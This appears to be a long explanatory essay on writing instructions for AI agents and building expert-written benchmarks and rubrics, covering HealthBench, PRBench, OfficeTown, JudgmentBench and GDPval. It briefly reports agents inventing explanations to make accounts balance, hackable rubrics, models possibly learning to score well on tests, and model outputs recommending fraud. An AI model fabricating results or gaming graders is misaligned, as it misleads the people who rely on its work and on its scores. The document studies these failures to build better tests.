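Long skills seem to help agents little. In the revised SkillsBench, skills of standard length added 21.5 points to the pass rate, while the longest added 0.7. Only five tasks had skills in the longest group, so this is weak evidence, but the failures in both benchmarks also suggest that extra material can distract an agent. When an expert wants to include thirty exceptions, it may be better to put the common ones in the main instructions and the rest in a reference file.

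Li and colleagues also examined tasks in the revised benchmark where skills lowered the pass rate. Some skills prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, and others led the agent to use a tool it couldn't fix when something went wrong. The researchers recommend that skill writers say when a method applies, mark optional steps and provide a simpler fallback.

Cheng and colleagues add that an agent should be free to change its method but not the standard the finished work must meet. For example, if the phones were down, the invoice agent could ask a colleague to confirm the bank details in person, but it still shouldn't release the payment without the supplier's confirmation. A good procedure clearly distinguishes requirements from the usual ways of meeting them.

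### What general specifications leave open

An agent's skills work alongside a much broader specification from its model's developer, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and care, and removed much of the detailed guidance on style. It explained that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, likewise relies mainly on explaining why Claude should behave in certain ways, with firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

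This approach makes sense for a model that must handle situations nobody foresaw, but good judgement can't replace knowledge of the job. A general concern about harm gives the invoice agent a reason to be suspicious of new bank details, but the agent still needs to be told which manager to alert and that this company distrusts any phone number changed in the past 90 days.

Professional duties also depend on a person's role. A tax adviser works for the client and may look for every lawful way to reduce the client's tax bill. An auditor who examines a company's accounts has to remain independent of that company. Both jobs require honesty and care, but those qualities don't determine how far an agent should take the client's side, so a developer has to specify the agent's role and may need a practitioner to explain what it involves.

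Experts have had some influence on the general documents. Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts while writing its constitution and expected to consult specialists in fields such as law and psychology on later versions. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 members of the public about the Model Spec in 2025 and made some changes as a result. Such consultation can improve general principles, but it is very different from asking a tax adviser to write instructions for handling a home sale.

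### Keeping instructions up to date

A skill that is correct when an expert writes it can be wrong a year later. In the earlier version of their study, Han and colleagues found three skills that did harm because their advice was for a different version of the software than the project used. Changes in the law can have the same effect. If Congress changed the residence rule for home sales, an agent with old instructions could give Anna a precise but wrong deadline.

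The expert can make the instructions easier to revise by separating habits from facts. Telling clients the last date that would still qualify is good practice whatever the residence rule is. The 24-month requirement and the $250,000 limit could change, so they belong in a reference file that gives the source of each figure and the date somebody last checked it. If the law changes, the developer must update the tests along with the file. Otherwise, the criterion about August 2027 would penalise an agent for applying the new law correctly.

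Somebody also has to notice when the law changes. Practitioners learn about new rules through their work, so a company with its own experts can make one of them responsible for each skill. A contractor who wrote a skill during a three-week project has no reason to keep checking it, so the developer may have to pay for regular reviews. Reviewing 40 skills for half an hour each every quarter would take 80 hours a year and cost $32,000 at $400 an hour. Users of free public skills may have nobody checking them for changes in the law.

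A new model is another reason to review old instructions. One skill in Han and colleagues' study improved GPT-5.4-mini's score by 41 points, largely because it led the agent to install the project's testing tools. The other configurations installed these tools without the skill, and it gave them no consistent benefit. Developers can identify redundant skills by running their existing tests with and without each skill, which takes no expert time if a program scores the results.

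They should be careful about deleting a skill just because it makes no difference in those tests. A hundred ordinary invoices may not include any fraud, so removing the check on bank details would appear to do no harm. The expert who wrote the check can better judge how often such frauds occur and how much one could cost.

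## Writing test tasks and rubrics, and checking them for errors

To test whether the invoice agent catches fraud, somebody has to decide what a fraudulent invoice looks like, which records the agent can see and what counts as handling the invoice correctly. Most large projects do this work in roughly the same order. Experts choose tasks, write the requests and files, list the criteria and give each one a weight. Other experts then review the tasks and criteria, and the developers try them on several AI systems and revise them.

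The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025 to test how well language models handle health conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations. Its rubrics contain 48,562 criteria. HealthBench scores single replies rather than long agent tasks, but benchmarks in other professions have copied its scoring method.

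### Choosing tasks and writing the request

Experts usually base tasks on real work, because an invented question can easily turn into an exam question with a textbook answer. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals to write 1,100 law and finance tasks for *PRBench*. They asked for questions that the professionals, their colleagues or their clients would care about, and discouraged theoretical ones.

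A random sample of real work would contain mostly easy cases, so test writers often add difficult ones. OpenAI did this for HealthBench Professional, a harder benchmark of clinicians' own questions released in April 2026. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a slide summary for clinicians, some physicians used ChatGPT in their normal work while others deliberately tried to make it fail. OpenAI selected 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates and included difficult ones about 3.5 times as often as they would otherwise have appeared.

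This selection leaves room for better models to improve their scores. It also means a score of 45 out of 100 doesn't show how a model would do on an average day in a clinic. The physicians judged difficulty using OpenAI's models, so the tasks may be somewhat harder for those than for competitors' models.

The choice of tasks also determines whose work the results apply to. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) examined 1,034 tasks from five health benchmarks. Of the 338 tasks whose country it could identify, 318 were set in the United States. A model could improve on all five benchmarks without getting better at advising a clinic in Kenya.

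After choosing a task, the expert writes the request, which should include what a practitioner would normally be told but not what they would be expected to notice. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged their experts to hint at the jurisdiction when it mattered. Without that hint, two lawyers could write different rubrics for the same question and both be right about the law where they practise.

A task's files need the same care. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from the work of simulated companies staffed by language models. In one task, an agent has to explain three discrepancies, totaling $1,117.50, in a company's accounts. One is a $42.50 difference in card payments, and the records needed to explain it are missing. A good answer leaves the $42.50 unexplained and lists the missing records. Because those records are missing, the task can expose an agent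 that invents an explanation to make the totals balance.

### Writing the criteria

Before writing any criteria, the experts on a Surge AI benchmark read several models' answers, which Szymanski and colleagues advise against. They then restated what the user wanted and why. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising a Spanish article on economics. A rubric based only on the request for help might reward a list of beginner's vocabulary.

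Akyürek and colleagues required each criterion to test a single thing, have a yes-or-no answer and contain all the information a grader would need. Together, the criteria had to cover everything in a perfect answer without counting any mistake twice.

The rule that each criterion should test a single thing can be taken too far. Suppose the rubric for Anna's condo sale had one criterion for giving a final closing date and another for the date being August 2027. An agent that told her August 2028 would earn half the points for advice that could make her lose the exclusion. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing the smallest *meaningful* unit, which here is the correct date.

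Most of HealthBench's criteria apply to only one conversation. Physicians also wrote 34 general criteria. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) calls these "consensus" criteria because OpenAI added one to a conversation only if at least two thirds of the clinicians agreed that it was relevant. General criteria make it easy to compare models on a single behaviour, such as referring emergencies, across many conversations, but they can't be used to check whether a model recommended the right dose for a particular patient.

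### Weights and scores

A HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Negative points are for things a good answer should avoid, and these criteria are common. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, used 41,180 HealthBench criteria, of which 12,218 described content to avoid. The score for one answer is

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points available

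Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give an example in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* in which their own company's medical assistant did badly. A clinician wrote that a patient with haemophilia was bleeding into a joint. The patient had received the missing clotting factor, but their blood pressure was still falling.

| Criterion | Points available | Met? | Points received |
|---|---|---|---|
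| Tells the clinician to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the clinician to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends more clotting factor, with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The answer scored −3 out of a possible 25 points, or −0.12, which Ravichandran and colleagues' version of the formula raises to 0. If the assistant had told the clinician to call for help immediately, it would have scored 17, or 0.68. If it had waited until the fifth sentence to say so, it would have scored 7, or 0.28. The two criteria about calling for help overlap, but together they distinguish immediate advice to call from late advice, and late advice from none.

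Raising negative scores to zero can hide dangerous answers. Suppose a model's two answers score −0.12 and 0.68. Their average is 0.28, but raising the negative score to zero first makes it 0.34. Akyürek and colleagues, who follow HealthBench's method, average the scores first and adjust only the overall result, so a harmful answer lowers the average more than a useless one.

*GAPS* (2025), a rival medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench's weights because nobody had to explain why one criterion mattered more than another. The criticism is reasonable, since one physician may give a criterion 7 points and another may give it 9. In PRBench, experts first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level. A "critically important" criterion, for example, has to get 8, 9 or 10 points. This makes the weights more consistent, though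 it still doesn't give a reason for them.

Developers also have to decide how much partial credit to give. Wei and colleagues report two scores, one that gives partial credit and another that counts a task as passed only if the agent meets every required criterion. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 50.7% of their tasks and GPT-5.6 Terra 39.4%, but Terra led on partial credit, 76.1 to 67.5. Fourteen of Claude's attempts scored zero because of evaluation failures, which explain only part of Terra's lead. A company that plans to have staff finish the agent's drafts might reasonably prefer Terra, while one that wants to send the work straight to clients should care more about complete passes.

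### What physicians could add to the models' answers

OpenAI also asked physicians to answer HealthBench's questions themselves. Physicians working alone scored lower than the September 2024 models, but they could improve those models' answers by editing them. The Decoder reports that by April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's newer models outscored the physicians.

OpenAI acknowledged that physicians don't normally write long replies to medical questions in a chat window. A rubric with many criteria rewards thoroughness, and a busy doctor may leave out things that a chatbot routinely includes. The result therefore shows that models had become better at writing such replies, but doesn't establish that they had become better at practicing medicine.

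OpenAI made the test fairer to physicians in HealthBench Professional by assigning each task to a physician in the relevant specialty, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The physicians scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product with medical search tools.

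The product's lead over the physicians varied by type of work. It scored 64.1 to their 32.1 on writing and documentation, and 51.0 to their 42.7 on questions about patient care. On difficult cases from clinicians' normal work, the difference was not statistically significant.

OpenAI wrote this test and sells the product that did best on it. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a separate comparison in which a panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by other physicians. OpenAI ran that study too, but physicians rated the answers by comparing them, so quirks of the HealthBench rubrics can't explain the result.

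These results don't make physicians unnecessary for writing tests. A person can know what a good answer needs and still leave some of it out when writing one, much as the surgeons did when they taught. OpenAI still has physicians review examples of its models' answers (more than 700,000 by June 2026) and turns their comments into new criteria. But a developer can no longer assume that an expert's own answer is the best available example.

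### Having a second expert review the work

The author of a task knows what every sentence was supposed to mean, so somebody else is more likely to notice that a sentence is unclear. The main benchmarks organise this review in different ways:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Criteria | Criteria per task | Who wrote and checked the rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 | 48,562 | 9.7 | Physicians wrote them |
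| HealthBench Professional | 525 | 1,135 | 2.2 | One physician wrote, another reviewed, and a final round settled ambiguities |
| PRBench | 1,100 | 19,356 | 17.6 | One expert wrote, a second edited, and an independent expert judged the result |
| ComplexConstraints | 75 | 1,559 | 20.8 | One expert wrote, a second reviewed, and a senior reviewer settled disputes |
| OfficeTown | 406 | 4,836 | 11.9 | A language model wrote, and experts reviewed almost all of the tasks |

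In PRBench's final check, the independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. If that rate held for the whole benchmark, the experts would disagree with about 1,200 criteria that had already passed one review.

OfficeTown gives a better idea of how much of a draft rubric reviewers change. Its 71 experts assessed 1,051 candidate tasks and their 32,274 criteria, and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria, or about one for every eight criteria. A language model wrote the drafts, so this rate doesn't show how often experts make mistakes in their own rubrics. The experts also checked whether each task was realistic and whether the agent had enough information to complete it.

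Reviewing a test doesn't help much if developers then change it without another review. Wei and colleagues cut their candidate tasks to 406 and adapted some of the remaining tasks and rubrics, partly after trying them on several models, but did not have people review the benchmark again. Twelve of the final tasks have no expert review on record.

### Trying the test on AI systems

Rubric writers can test whether a model grader applies a criterion correctly. In Mehta and colleagues' procedure, the writer grades one answer by hand and checks that the model grader gives the same verdict. The writer then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the grader's verdict changes too. In Anna's case, the writer could replace August 2027 with August 2028 in a good answer. If the grader still passed the answer, the criterion would need rewriting.

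One of the benchmark's criteria required a poem to avoid alliteration. The grader failed a poem for containing the words "his heart", which no reader would have noticed. The author changed the criterion to specify repeated stressed consonants at the start of words, and the grader then judged both versions correctly. A second human expert would probably have missed this problem, because a person would have understood the original wording.

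Trials also show how hard a task is. If every system passes or every system fails, the task doesn't help compare them, so Mehta and colleagues aimed for tasks that current models sometimes complete. A company testing its own agent should still keep a simple fraud case that every recent model has passed, because the company could lose a lot of money if a new version fails it.

### Eight ways a rubric can fail

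Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, made a list of common faults by having three experts criticise 85 rubrics. The experts revised the list over four rounds until they stopped finding new kinds of fault. They then used it to label a separate set of rubrics, some written by people and some by language models. The examples in this table are from the paper:

| Fault | Example | Human-written rubrics | Model-written rubrics |
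|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | A summary must be "clear and sufficiently detailed" | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic | One ten-point criterion covers accuracy, clarity, length and interest | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Ungrounded | The totals for 30 invoices must be correct, but the rubric doesn't give the totals | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | A haiku about winter must include five academic citations | 63.2% | 20.0% |
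| Missing criteria | The request is for a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and grammar | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Hackable | Any ten advantages and ten disadvantages earn full marks, relevant or not | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| Low signal | A database query earns points for being helpful and polite | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Redundant | Clear writing, clear prose and easy reading each earn five points | 26.3% | 23.3% |

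The first three faults make a rubric unreliable, because two graders could give the same answer different scores. With rigid or missing criteria, graders may agree on a score that doesn't measure quality. For example, they may agree on whether a haiku has five citations, but this doesn't show whether the haiku is good. The last three faults make scores less useful for telling good work from bad, or for rewarding good work in training.

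Models often write vague criteria, as they did in Szymanski and colleagues' study, while people are more likely to insist on something the task doesn't require. An accountant who always uses a certain spreadsheet layout might make it a criterion and penalise an agent for using a different but good one. Reviewers should therefore ask whether a competent colleague could do the job well and still fail the criterion.

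The percentages are less precise than they look, because they are consistent with samples of only 19 human-written rubrics and 30 model-written ones. The two groups also came from different collections with different kinds of task. The labels involve judgement too, and any two of the experts agreed about 87% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.64.

### Do these faults change the scores?

Rubrics can have these faults even after several physicians have approved them. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) used language models to look for them in HealthBench Professional. One model flagged 29.6% of the criteria as combining several requirements, and another flagged 11.4%. The models also differed widely in which criteria they flagged as faulty, so these figures are weak evidence of how common the faults are.

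Dixit and Hosseini then tested the effect of combined criteria directly. Suppose a criterion gives nine points for mentioning at least one of three treatments. An answer that mentions one treatment gets all nine points, but it gets only three if the researchers split the criterion into three parts worth three points each. If the original criterion requires *all* three treatments, splitting it raises the same answer's score from zero to three.

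Scores moved in the directions this arithmetic predicts. Splitting "at least one" criteria lowered scores by as much as 15.9 points in the conversations that contained them. Across the whole benchmark, with every combined criterion split and the same grader for all six models, average scores fell by only 0.6 to 2.9 points, and the models' ranking did not change. A developer could therefore ignore the problem when choosing between models, but not when deciding whether a medical assistant meets a minimum score for release.

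Dixit and Hosseini advise authors to split combined criteria, which is usually but not always right. In the haemophilia case, the clinician could call an ambulance, the emergency department, intensive care staff or a rapid response team, depending on where the patient was. Splitting these options into four criteria would penalise a sensible answer for not recommending all of them. Only somebody who knows the work can tell whether the author meant "at least one".

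### Wrong answers from real experts

A criterion can be clear and still be wrong. David Rein and colleagues used an unusually careful procedure to prevent such errors in GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry published in 2023. An expert wrote each question, a second expert in the same field answered it and suggested changes, and the first expert revised it. Another expert then answered the revised version. Finally, three experts in other fields tried to answer it, with unlimited use of the web.

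The experts chose the official answer 65% of the time. The outsiders chose it 34% of the time, against 25% for guessing, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average. The outsiders' poor results show that the answers were hard to look up, but not that they were right. When the researchers left out clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards, the experts' score rose to 74%. Where the experts still disagreed with the official answer, it may have been wrong, or the question may have been too hard even for a specialist.

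Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions released in 2025, was checked less thoroughly. Its reviewers did not have to verify an author's full reasoning if that would take more than about five minutes. The research organisation FutureHouse later examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published evidence contradicted 29% of the answers. The exam's organisers reviewed a similar group of questions and found that experts disputed about 18%.

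The organisers accepted only questions that leading models had failed to answer, which probably made the errors more common. Suppose that 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and that a model correctly answers 80% of the sound questions but never gives the wrong official answer on the others. The model would then fail 19 of the 95 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones. Keeping only the questions it failed would raise the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%.

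The same thing can happen whenever a developer looks for tasks that the best models fail, and the problem gets worse as models improve. If the model in this example answered 95% of the sound questions correctly, about half of the remaining questions would be faulty. Expert review is therefore most valuable after this selection, when there are fewer questions to check and a larger share of them are faulty.

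### Damaging answers on purpose

Another way to check a rubric is to make an answer worse and see whether its score falls. *RubricRobustness* did this with two widely used grading systems, one for medical questions and one for general ones, by reversing the meaning of statements, removing parts of answers and adding irrelevant text. The model graders reliably detected the reversed statements but often failed to lower the score for irrelevant text.

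*RubricAtlas* (2026) tried something similar with 30 research reports written by agents. Each report had to answer a set of questions. When the researchers deleted the passages that answered one question, the score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one model grader and from 0.57 to 0.19 with another. Scores for unrelated questions hardly changed. Repeating paragraphs, or adding 40% more text on an unrelated subject, made no detectable difference, though a test of 30 reports could have missed a change of up to about three points.

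A grader that ignores irrelevant text may be applying its rubric correctly. If all the criteria concern what an answer should contain, adding an irrelevant page doesn't change whether the answer meets them. The rubric's author has to decide whether padding matters. It might not matter in a reference document, but it could cause a clinician dealing with an emergency to miss the important sentence.

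To discourage padding, HealthBench Professional deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, so a 4,000-character answer loses about 5.9 points. This rule is easy to apply but crude, since it treats a necessary warning and a pointless digression alike. PRBench's experts could instead write a negative criterion for a particular distraction, such as discussing a section of the US tax code irrelevant to the client's question.

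### How quickly tests wear out

HealthBench was useful for comparing leading models for about a year and a half. GPT-4o scored 32 out of 100 and o3 about 60, and OpenAI later reported 67 for GPT-5. By November 2026, *InclusionMed* had left HealthBench out of its main ranking because the scores were too close together to separate the models well. It tested eight recent models, from GPT-6 Astra to the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B, and the standard deviation of their scores was no more than 4 points. It also rejected three older tests of medical knowledge because the best three models all scored at least 85.

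If some criteria are too rigid or wrong, even an ideal answer will lose points, and good models may all reach similar scores. A test can therefore stop being useful well before any model gets full marks. A developer who sees scores level off at 70 should have experts examine the criteria that every model fails before concluding that the models still have much room to improve.

Newer tests for agents may not last as long. When OfficeTown appeared in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra already passed 74.4% of its tasks. GPT-5.4, the model OpenAI was using in its product for clinicians in April 2026, passed 30.5%. Astra still missed at least one critical requirement in about a fifth of the tasks, so its failures were not all minor.

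Scores can also rise because developers train models on similar material. Wei and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on work from their simulated companies. Its pass rate on APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark for agents that do professional work, rose from 9.4% to 19.4%, although APEX-Agents was not part of the training. The model may have become better at office work, or it may partly have learned how to score well on such tests. Akyürek and colleagues kept some of PRBench's tasks private to check whether later models had been trained on the public ones.

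Developers can sometimes replace a test in parts. In InclusionMed's results for HealthBench Professional, the median score of ten leading models was 78.5 on the management of healthcare services but 53.0 on planning and carrying out treatment. Experts who have time to write only a few new tasks could start with management, where the existing questions leave models the least room to improve.

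## Grading by rubric or by comparison when experts disagree

An expert who grades an agent's work can score each piece against a rubric, or read two pieces and choose the better one, which is called pairwise comparison. Suppose two agents each draft a letter to Anna about her condo. With a rubric, a tax adviser checks each letter for the August 2027 deadline and the other criteria, then adds up the points. In a comparison, the adviser reads both letters and picks the one they would rather send.

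A rubric takes an expert hours to write, but people with less training can often apply it afterwards. A comparison needs no preparation, and it lets experts apply standards they can't put into words, such as whether a letter would reassure a nervous client. But an expert has to make every comparison, and the result shows only which piece was better.

### JudgmentBench

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues released what they believe is the first test of grading by rubric and by comparison with the same experts on the same professional tasks. They recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. The 30 tasks came from the legal AI company Harvey and included rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favour and preparing questions for potential jurors. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task, and other experts had reviewed it.

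To compare the methods fairly, the researchers needed answers whose quality they knew without using either method. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including depth of analysis, precision and handling of ambiguity. They kept the differences subtle so that the comparisons wouldn't be too easy. When GPT-5.4 judged pairs of answers, it preferred excellent to good 69% of the time, and good to intermediate 67% of the time.

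For each task, a lawyer received three answers, one at each level. The lawyer either scored all three with the rubric or compared every pair without the option of a tie. Lawyers switched methods from one task to the next.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

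A rank correlation is 1 when two orders match exactly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the higher-level answer won the comparison or got the higher rubric score, with tied scores counting as half a win.

Comparisons have a very large advantage on rank correlation and a modest one on win rate, because the rank correlation pools all the lawyers' judgements on a task before checking the order, while the win rate checks each judgement separately. Suppose 17 lawyers, about the average in this study, compare each pair of levels, and 11 of them choose the higher-level answer in each pair. The win rate is 65%, but the majority is right about all three pairs, so the rank correlation is 1.

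If each lawyer independently has a 66.9% chance of being right, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. The real results were similar, with pooled comparisons putting two levels in the right order on 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the pair.

Pooling scores from more graders doesn't fix a rubric that measures the wrong things, because it only makes the average score more precise. The average rubric scores put two levels in the right order on 53% to 60% of tasks, barely better than chance. Two answers from different levels got the same score on a single criterion about three quarters of the time. Most criteria evidently covered content that both answers included or both left out.

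A developer who can pay many experts to rank a few agents should care more about the rank correlation. A developer who asks a single lawyer to choose between two similar drafts should expect the lawyer to choose wrongly about a third of the time, based on the win rate.

### Length and other limits

The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a lawyer who always chose the longer answer would have got an almost perfect result. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues generated new lower-level answers that were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. They had preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time before the change, but only 43.7% of the time afterwards.

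The researchers estimated the effect of length with a simple model. *L* is the number of percentage points the excellent answer gains by being longer, and *Q* is its advantage from everything else. If being shorter costs it as much as being longer gains it, then

50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3

50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

This gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage over chance. The estimate is rough, and everything else could plausibly account for anywhere from 6% to 57%.

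A longer analysis may cover more exceptions, so lawyers who preferred longer answers were not necessarily biased. The new lower-level answers may also have been better than the originals in other ways. But nobody scored the new answers with the rubrics, so it is unclear how much of the comparisons' advantage over rubrics would remain if length no longer indicated quality.

The most experienced lawyers agreed least often with the intended ranking. Those with 20 or more years of practice chose the higher-level answer 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The most experienced group may have been worse at the task or less impressed by long documents.

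Prompting a model to be better or worse in six respects at once also makes the differences between drafts unusually tidy. Real drafts are often mixed, with a deep analysis that is hard to follow or a clear one that misses something. The poor result for rubrics applies to these 30 rubrics, all from one company's collection of American commercial legal work. Rubrics written to capture subtler differences might have done much better.

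### How the cost grows

With three outputs, an expert makes three judgements whichever method they use. At the median times, rubric scoring takes about 14 minutes and comparison about six. But *n* outputs need *n* rubric scores, while comparing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 judgements, so the advantage disappears at about six outputs:

| Outputs | Rubric scores | Every pair | Each output in four pairs |
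|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 (14 minutes) | 3 (6 minutes) | not possible |
| 6 | 6 (28 minutes) | 15 (29 minutes) | 12 (23 minutes) |
| 10 | 10 (47 minutes) | 45 (86 minutes) | 20 (38 minutes) |
| 20 | 20 (95 minutes) | 190 (365 minutes) | 40 (77 minutes) |

The last column assumes that experts judge only a sample of pairs. If each output appears in *k* pairs, the number of judgements is *nk*/2, which grows no faster than the number of rubric scores. At these speeds, sampling takes less expert time than rubric scoring if each output appears in fewer than five pairs.

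Sampling works because a statistical model can estimate the results of pairs nobody has judged. Yang and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output a strength and predicts how often one will beat another. If A beats B twice as often as it loses, and B does the same against C, the model predicts that A will beat C four times as often as it loses. This assumes experts are judging a single kind of quality. If they prefer A to B for its depth and B to C for its clarity, A may beat C less often than the model predicts.

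Four judgements per output are also very few when each has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. In JudgmentBench, each level on each task was compared about 34 times. A developer can learn more from a few comparisons by using the results so far to pair outputs that seem about equally good, since comparing the best draft with the worst reveals little.

Sampled comparisons may also take longer than 1.92 minutes. Each lawyer in the study compared the same three answers in all three pairs, so by the third comparison they had already read both answers. If a developer spreads the pairs among many experts, the experts will more often have to read two new answers for a comparison.

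These figures don't include the time spent writing the rubrics. If a rubric takes five hours to write and review, experts could make about 156 comparisons in the same time at the JudgmentBench speed. The writing time matters less for a test that a developer will run on every new version of an agent.

Rubrics also show what to fix. If an agent's letters to clients keep losing comparisons, its developer still has to work out why, whereas a rubric might show that the agent leaves out deadlines. And comparisons have no minimum standard. If neither letter warns Anna about August 2027, the adviser must still choose one, and she could lose the exclusion by relying on it.

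### GDPval

Comparisons measure absolute quality better when one of the two pieces is a professional's work. OpenAI used this method for *GDPval*, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, film editors and property managers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation ranked the models' work against the task writer's without knowing which was which.

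The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok's responses sometimes included its name. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the experts also had some help from detailed rubrics, which the task writers produced for their occupations to make the grading more consistent.

OpenAI's comparisons took more than an hour each on average, so the two minutes in JudgmentBench are a poor estimate for work that includes spreadsheets, slides or video. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which gives nine comparisons per task. For 220 tasks, that is 1,980 comparisons per model, or about 2,000 hours if each takes an hour.

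To measure agreement, *GDPval* gives a verdict the value 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with verdicts *H*₁ and *H*₂,

agreement = 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

When one grader picks a winner and the other calls a tie, they are therefore counted as half agreeing. On this measure, experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and OpenAI's model grader agreed with them 65.7% of the time. Two graders who chose winners by coin toss would agree 50% of the time, so the experts were about 21 points better than chance and the model grader about 16. OpenAI did not consider the model grader reliable enough to replace the experts.

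Agreement also depends on how similar the pieces are. The experts agreed more about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. An agreement rate can therefore fall as agents improve, even if the graders are as good as before. For the same reason, a lower rate doesn't show that one group of experts is less competent than another that graded different work.

OpenAI also asked other experts to review the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's. In about 23% of their ratings, they thought the model's work was better. They rated about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% as catastrophic, for failures such as wrong diagnoses or recommendations to commit fraud. The original comparisons had counted a dangerous answer and a slightly dull one equally as losses.

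Scores have risen quickly. In September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The current best models may do better, but the news site EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI gave no score when it announced GPT-6 Astra that autumn.

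Artificial Analysis' newer *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* uses the same 220 public tasks but compares models with each other. It puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1866, although the next two models are within ten points and the margin of error is 26. These ratings can't show how often a model would beat a professional, but they avoid a growing problem with the original method. Once most strong models beat the professional's work, comparing them with it does little to tell them apart. OpenAI expected this and suggested replacing the professional's work with that of stronger models over time.

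### Why physicians disagree

Experts who use a rubric also disagree. For its HealthBench benchmark, OpenAI had 186 physicians check models' answers against the benchmark's 34 general criteria, producing 60,896 verdicts. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 pairs of one answer and one criterion. Physicians disagreed about whether the answer met the criterion in 22.5% of them.

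Agreement on 77.5% of cases is weaker than it sounds, because physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. Two people giving random verdicts at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases, so the kappa is only about 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas then looked at why some verdicts were "met" and others were not. Differences between physicians, such as in how strict they were, explained 2.4% of the variance, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the individual case or on chance.

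Part of that 81.8% reflects real differences between answers, where every physician correctly saw that one answer met a criterion and another didn't. A rough calculation from the disagreement rate suggests that this part is about 20 percentage points. The other 60 or so come from physicians judging the same case differently for reasons other than general strictness.

A developer would therefore gain little by finding and replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians. Removing the verdicts of the seven most extreme physicians changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Matching physicians to cases in their own specialty didn't seem to help either, but this test was weak because the researchers had to guess specialties from the cases each physician had graded.

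Whether hiring more graders would help depends on why physicians disagree, which the data can't show. Suppose each physician makes a random mistake on 13% of cases. Two of them would then disagree on about 23% of cases, close to the actual rate, and the majority verdict of three physicians would be right 95% of the time. Suppose instead that physicians never make mistakes, but the profession is evenly divided on 45% of cases. Two physicians would again disagree on about 23% of cases, but in the divided cases the majority verdict would depend entirely on which three physicians the developer had hired.

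To distinguish these situations, a developer can give experts some of the same cases again a few weeks later. Experts who change their verdicts are inconsistent, while those who repeat them probably hold different views. Repeating fifty cases at two minutes each would take an expert less than two hours. No HealthBench physician graded a case twice, but in a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-examined biopsies they had diagnosed with atypia, or abnormal cells, gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

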